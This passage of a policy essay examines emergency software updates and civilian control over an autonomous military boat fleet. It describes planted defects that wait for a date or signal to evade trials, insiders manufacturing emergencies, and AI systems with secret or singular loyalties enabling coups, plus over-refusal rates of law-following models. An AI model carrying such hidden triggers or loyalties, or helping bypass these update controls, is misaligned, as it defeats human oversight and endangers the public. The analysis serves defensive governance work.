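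CrowdStrike already released new program code in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July file held settings, which the company stressed were "not code", so it went to every connected customer at once. The company's reason, much like Hegseth's, was that intruders change their methods quickly and defenders have to keep up. After the July release, it introduced staged releases for these files too, with a period of observation at each stage, and let customers decide when and where to install them.

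A military program could easily make the same mistake with a target library. If all the harbour boats loaded a faulty library within the same hour, the port would have no defence until technicians had reached each boat.

### An emergency procedure

A force can get much of the speed and keep some of the caution if it does most of the work before the emergency. The main step is to approve limits within which units may adjust settings themselves. For example, the board could test the boats' radios on 12 channels and approve all 12, and a crew ashore could then escape a jammer in seconds by switching channels. Settings can interact, so testers should also try the extremes together. Five settings with two extremes each give 32 combinations, which is a manageable number to test.

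Limits set in advance work for changing radio channels, adjusting restart schedules and tightening thresholds, but not for retraining weights, because testing two models provides little evidence about how a third will behave.

A correction outside the limits normally goes to the full board. Continuous authorization may then let the team release it without a new security decision. If people are dying in the meantime, the fleet needs a faster process, such as this one.

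| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The fleet's duty commander declares an emergency in writing and explains why no workaround will do |
| Hours 0 to 6 | Engineers write the smallest change that fixes the fault, and testers run a short set of tests on identification, firing and restarting |
| Hour 6 | One operator, one tester and one lawyer from a list drawn up in peacetime approve the change |
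| Hours 6 to 30 | 5 per cent of the boats run it |
| Hour 30 | The other boats install it, if the trial has gone well |
| Day 14 | It expires, unless the full board has approved it |
| Day 21 | People who did not approve it report on the whole episode |

The approval list should be short because everyone on it may have to be reached in the middle of the night. Each approver needs two deputies with the same training. Approvers and deputies should sign with the same keys they use for any other update. The boats should have no special emergency mode, because a single key that let an update skip the usual signatures would be the most valuable thing in the fleet to steal.

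AI can now write a correction in minutes, so review is the slow part. Harper reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that needs the same review and security testing as human-written code. Urgency does not justify relaxing that requirement. Keeping the change small is a better way to save time, since three tired people can read 20 lines properly but not 2,000.

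Because an emergency change expires, someone has to finish testing it. If the full tests take ten days and begin on the day of release, the board has a few days left to decide before the change expires. The board can grant one extension. The three emergency approvers can't, because they could then keep an untested change in service indefinitely. The original fault returns when the change expires, so a boat should go back to the previous version in port, with its crew warned, and never during an engagement.

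Before release, engineers should practise returning to the old version on a boat that has already run the new one, because the new software may have converted stored files into a format that the old software can't read. Each boat should keep both versions and automatically load the old one if two attempts to start the new one fail, because a crashed computer can't download a correction. The keyholders can sign the instruction to go back when they sign the release, so that nobody has to find them again in a hurry. That instruction should expire quickly, because an enemy who obtained it could undo the fix.

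The later reviewers, who took no part in the approval, should ask whether there was a real emergency and whether a workaround existed, as one did at Dhahran. They should also compare the results of the full tests with those of the day's trial.

### What a day's trial is worth

As an invented example, suppose a correction would save two lives a day and the full tests take ten days. If the force skips the tests, there is a 5 per cent chance that the correction contains a defect that would kill 300 people.

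- Waiting for the tests costs 2 × 10 = 20 lives.
- Releasing at once costs 0.05 × 300 = 15 lives on average.
- Trying the correction on 5 per cent of the fleet for a day leaves the other 95 per cent without it, which costs 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 lives. A defect would do its harm in only a twentieth of the fleet, which costs 0.05 × 0.05 × 300 = 0.75 lives on average. The total is about 2.7.

The calculation assumes that the full tests would find any defect and that deaths from a defect would be spread evenly over the fleet. The third figure also assumes that the trial will reveal the defect. If the trial misses it, the other 95 per cent of the fleet installs the defective update too, which adds as many as 0.05 × 0.95 × 300 = 14.25 deaths.

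| Chance that the trial reveals a defect | Expected deaths with a one-day trial |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 9.8 |
| 20% | 14.1 |
| 0% | 16.9 |

If the trial has less than about a 13 per cent chance of revealing the defect, it is worse than releasing the correction at once, because the delay loses more lives than the trial saves. Even a trial with no chance of revealing the defect is better than waiting ten days, but this depends on the assumed 5 per cent chance that the correction is defective. If that chance were 10 per cent, immediate release would lead to 30 expected deaths, and the trial would be better than waiting only if it had at least a 42 per cent chance of revealing the defect.

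A longer trial may help. If each day has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a defect that earlier days missed, expected deaths fall from 9.8 with a one-day trial to 8.1 with two days, then rise to 8.2 with three. Two days is the best length in this case, though three days is almost as good.

A trial's chance of revealing a defect depends on what triggers the defect. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers almost at once, so a trial on a few hundred machines would have caught it within minutes. Patriot's clock fault did serious harm only after 20 hours of continuous running, so a trial in which crews restarted the system every morning would never have shown it. Trials can also miss defects that only rare events trigger. If the whole fleet meets ten hospital ships a day, a twentieth of the fleet has only about a 39 per cent chance of meeting one during a one-day trial. The trial boats should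 therefore come from the busiest places as well as the quiet ones, and testers should show them recorded images of whatever they are unlikely to meet.

### A planted change that waits

A trial can reveal accidental defects because they occur in trials as they do in ordinary use. Someone who plants a defect can anticipate the trial and make the defect wait for a date next month, a place the trial boats never go or a coded radio signal. The chance of a trial revealing it is then close to zero, and running the trial for longer doesn't help. SolarWinds' customers ran updates containing a backdoor for months in ordinary use before anyone found it.

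Keeping an emergency change small protects against sabotage better than the trial does, because reviewers can read every line of a small change. They can't check a model's weights this way, so emergency approvers should refuse a retrained model if a change of settings or a restart would work well enough for two weeks.

Expiry also gives some protection against planted code. If the emergency version expires on day 14, a trigger set for day 30 never fires. This works only if the permanent correction is different software. If the board takes the obvious course of testing the emergency version and then adopting it, the planted code stays in service. Where time allows, a second team that has not seen the first team's code should write the permanent correction.

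### Declaring an emergency

Under the ordinary route, a change to how the boats fire needs approval from the full board and the fleet commander, plus ten days of tests. The emergency route needs only three approvals and a few hours of tests. Whoever can declare an emergency can therefore choose the weaker checks for any change. They only have to describe the situation as urgent, which will usually be believable in a war.

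An insider might create the emergency, for instance by finding a fault, keeping quiet about it until a crisis, and then offering a correction prepared months earlier. An enemy could introduce a new jammer mainly to make the force rush out an update that the enemy had already corrupted. Auditors should closely examine any correction that appears within minutes of an emergency being declared, though this sign is becoming less useful as AI writes code faster.

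The January strategy makes the problem worse because it sets no conditions for the Barrier Removal Board to waive a requirement and no end date for waivers. Officials who must always weigh risks as if they were at war have no ordinary procedure to return to. The board could perhaps also waive Directive 3000.09's senior reviews of autonomous weapons, because they are required by department policy and not by statute.

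A force can limit the emergency power by barring whoever declares the emergency from writing or approving the change. The declaration should name the fault and the affected machines, and lapse after 72 hours. An outside civilian office should get a copy at once, even if it can't answer in time.

No one should use the emergency route to change the keys, the logs, the list of approvers or the limits reserved to civilian authority, because someone with emergency power for a few hours could use it to make their control permanent. The harbour boats' program can enforce part of this rule by rejecting any emergency update that changes those files.

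Finally, someone outside the fleet should count the emergency releases. If 40 of a year's 50 releases took the fast route, either the ordinary route is too slow for the war and the board needs more testers, or people are calling routine changes urgent.

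## Keeping the approvers under lawful civilian direction

A head of government could lawfully appoint people who would approve an update that frees the force from the law, if given the power to choose the board members, authorizing officials and keyholders, instruct them, and replace any who refuse. Giving a minister these powers still seems natural, because democracies expect their armed forces to obey elected civilians.

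Suppose the harbour boats' software keeps them out of the river beside parliament, and a president whom parliament is about to remove orders an update that lifts this limit. The limit cannot protect parliament if the approvers have to obey. But a power to refuse would let a few unelected people overrule the government, and they might use it wrongly in another case.

### Letting elected leaders change any setting

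The case for giving elected leaders the final say rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president who sets bad rules of engagement but can't remove a keyholder. An official or supplier who blocks a lawful update because it seems unwise has taken over a decision that belongs to the government. Laws also change, and if the legislature permitted something that the boats' software still forbade, anyone who kept the old limit in place would be obstructing the law.

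The White House applied this reasoning to suppliers in its June 2026 memorandum, after the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year and report them to two of the President's advisers. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

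The memorandum defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so it doesn't claim that a president may order anything at all. But if only the President's own appointees decide what is lawful, their mistakes may never reach anyone who could correct them.

### Dividing the power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the opposite danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways.

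- **Singular loyalty:** the systems that replace soldiers and officials openly obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** the systems have a hidden loyalty to a person or group.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Singular loyalty is the hardest to prevent through update controls because it may arise without a plot. In one scenario, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The military, in a hurry, trains the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority.

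Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so Davidson and colleagues don't want any one person to command that much automated force. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, or a large group could act only on orders that several people had approved, possibly with a court able to veto them. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers, and to fit weapons with a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network.

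More speculatively, they suggest barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A camera model can't identify the nationality of a boat's crew, so a limit on where the harbour fleet's boats may go would be much easier to build.

A related proposal, law-following AI, would train government systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. If the president told the patrol-planning model to have the boats stop legislators' ferries, it would judge the order unlawful and refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists open questions, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one.

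Those questions are hardest to answer in the most important cases, such as a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree about the law and the president's lawyers can write a persuasive opinion for the model to read. Mistaken refusals are also a problem. If a fleet received 5,000 lawful orders a day and its model wrongly refused one in 1,000, the model would refuse about five a day, perhaps some of them in combat.

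Law-following AI also can't replace control of updates, because retraining could remove its refusals to act unlawfully. A supplier may hesitate to build in these refusals now that a federal appeals court has treated training a model to decline tasks as a form of manipulation. The government would probably have to require them.

All three dangers depend on AI far more capable than today's. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading commercial model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But they argue that some safeguards cannot be removed without another party's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

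### Relying on officers

Others would trust professional officers, who risk punishment for carrying out a plainly illegal order and, in the United States, swear loyalty to the Constitution. Officers can consider context that no rules file includes, and they don't need special software to do it. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks their refusals probably prevented something worse.

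The protection that officers provide by refusing illegal orders shrinks as software replaces them. Suppose an illegal order must pass through four officers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). If software that never refuses replaces three of the officers, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but losing three of them would still make a refusal less likely.

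The loss of human checks may begin in planning staffs, well before armed machines replace soldiers. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon used many AI decision aids to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He contrasted them with conventional planning, in which many people with different expertise check one another.

The duty to refuse illegal orders is also hard to apply to updates. An order to fire on parliament is plainly illegal, but an update that redraws a patrol area may look like routine maintenance to the officer who signs it. Officers can fulfill that duty only if the board has told them which changes alter a legal limit.

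### What each approach gives up

The American political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished assertive from delegative control in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of control over nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means of preventing use, such as coded locks. Under delegative control, they leave more of the decision to officers and rely on the officers' professionalism. Leaders want the weapons to work whenever they order their use and never otherwise. Assertive control makes unauthorized use less likely, but it also makes the weapons more likely to fail when the country needs them.

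If the minister's staff hold every key, control of updates is fully assertive. No officer can change the boats' targets without permission, but nobody can send a correction if an attack cuts off the capital, and nothing restrains the minister. Relying on officers is delegative control, which keeps the fleet working without the capital, but the officers could obstruct a lawful policy they dislike or stage a coup of their own.

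Feaver's scale concerns how far civilians trust soldiers, so it doesn't fully capture how power is divided among institutions. A country could keep tight civilian control over its officers without letting one civilian hold all the keys. Decisions would be slower, and voters might find it harder to tell whom to blame for a bad one.

Automation can also move a force towards assertive control without anyone deciding that it should, if software takes over decisions that the written rules still leave to local commanders.

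### Five arrangements and four events

The differences are easier to judge in particular cases. The president might dismiss the whole board, fill the vacancies with acting officials, or secretly waive the board's approval. Or a minority of approvers might block an update that would take a hospital off the target list, even though the president has done nothing wrong.

| Arrangement | Dismissed board | Acting appointees | Secret waiver | Minority blocks a needed update |
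|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Help only if the law limits the grounds for removal | No help once a term ends | No help, because the waiver bypasses the board | Make it worse, because the government can't replace the blockers |
| Lawyer's certificate for any change to a legal limit | Helps if the president can't dismiss the lawyer too | Fails if an acting lawyer can sign | Helps if the boats reject files without one | No effect, unless the change moves a legal limit |
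| Notice to the legislature | Reveals it but can't reverse it | Reveals who signed | Helps if the notice doesn't depend on whoever granted the waiver | No effect, unless the update has to wait for a reply |
| Keys split between ministry and service | Helps unless both obey the same leader | Fails if keys pass automatically with the office | Helps, because a waiver isn't a signature | Makes it worse, because either side can block |
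| More than one supplier | Little help | Little help | One of them may report the request | Helps if a supplier is the one blocking |

American experience suggests that a fixed term alone gives an official little protection against dismissal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has a four-year term but serves at the President's pleasure, and Donald Trump dismissed General Charles Brown in February 2025, less than halfway through his. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force the same month. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with those lawyers' independent advice, but it didn't protect their jobs. The Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal by the President, for instance in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020).

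Acting appointments can do similar damage less visibly. In the United States, an acting official can ordinarily serve for 210 days in a post that requires Senate confirmation, long enough for 30 weekly updates. The under secretaries who approve autonomous weapons hold such posts. A better rule would let acting officials approve ordinary corrections but not changes to legal limits.

Splitting the signing keys between the ministry and the service does little to constrain an American president, who commands both. At least one signature would have to come from someone the president can't dismiss at will.

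A drawback of buying from several suppliers is that a leader who wants an illegal change can ask more companies and needs only one to agree.

A waiver can easily undo a written limit. Under a revised Department of Homeland Security policy, the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that waivers require no notice to Congress and have no expiry date.

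The Pentagon's counter-drone memo shows one way to deal with a minority of approvers who block an update. If an approver doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. These deadlines suit most updates. But when an update would change a legal limit, an appeal to the Secretary would give the decision to one of the people the veto is meant to restrain, so a court should hear those appeals.

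### What American law requires

Congress has added a reporting duty to each of the last three annual defence authorization acts. The Congressional Research Service lists these duties in its primer on autonomous weapons.

| Act | What the Secretary must report to the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
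| 2025, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days after the waiver |

Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior officials' review for "urgent military need". The waiver notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130g*. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the public version could contain little information. The 2026 act also added legal reviews to the annual report, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

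These duties let Congress learn of a waiver but not prevent one. A weapon could operate for a month before the committees heard that it had skipped the review. The committees also depend on the department to report honestly, because the law creates no automatic record they could check.

The gaps are wider for software updates. If a service decides that a retrained model isn't substantially different from the approved one, the service needs no waiver, so there is none to report. A weapon that falls under one of the directive's exemptions needs no waiver either. The duty to report also covers only waivers of this directive and its successors, so it would not apply if the Barrier Removal Board waived a test or an authority to operate that some other policy required.

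Forethought points out that the government could also rescind the directive at any time. Section 251 would presumably require notice of that, but the committees couldn't stop it. Unless a new directive replaced the old one, there would be no more waivers to report. None of the three duties covers the dismissal of a board member, an authorizing official or a keyholder.

Congress may close some of these gaps. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would create a repository of failures, near misses and unintended behaviour, according to the Arms Control Association. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require continuous monitoring for design changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. Neither proposal is law, and House and Senate negotiators were still working on the 2027 act when Defense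 Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

A notice is useful only if its recipients want to act on it. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so an opposition party will soon receive the notices. The Democrats may find it harder to check the notices with suppliers. Trump has told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

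### Who appoints, instructs and removes

The conflict eases if the rules depend on the kind of change. An elected leader should be able to order the boats back to port, tighten any setting or restore an approved version without anyone's consent. The government should also have the final say on ordinary updates that pass the usual tests. Only changes to a short list of legal limits need approval from people the government can't easily replace. A plotter could misuse even the power to restrain the boats by sending them home before an armed group arrived by river, so the legislature should hear of such orders at once.

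For the harbour fleet, the rules might look like this.

| Approver | Who appoints | Who may instruct | Who may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | The member's own organization; the minister for the civilian seat | The minister, in writing, on policy but not on test results or the law | The appointing organization, with written reasons to the legislature |
| Authorizing official | The head of the operating command, with the minister's consent | The same | The minister, with written reasons to the legislature |
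| Keyholder for ordinary updates | The head of the office that holds the key | That office, but only to sign files that the board has approved | The head of the office |
| Keyholder for legal limits | The government, with the legislature's consent, for a fixed term | Nobody, except by statute | A court, for misconduct or incapacity |

An approver who refuses should have to give a legal or technical reason in writing. Believing the policy is unwise would not count as a reason, and this restriction addresses much of the complaint about unelected officials.

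The Supreme Court's decisions on dismissal would make the last row difficult to adopt in the United States. Giving Congress its own key would probably fail too, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. Congress could instead write the limits into statute. A president would then need a new law to remove them, and a keyholder who refused to sign would have clear legal grounds.

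Suppose seven people hold the keys for legal limits, five must sign any change, and one seven-year term ends each year. A president who serves four years appoints four of the seven, so the president would still need a signature from someone appointed earlier to lift a limit. But the three remaining holders could also block a change that voters had elected the president to make. The legislature should be able to end the deadlock by passing a law that changes the limit, after which the holders would have to sign. A president with an obedient majority could also get that law passed, but the legislature would have to pass it in public, with the votes on record.
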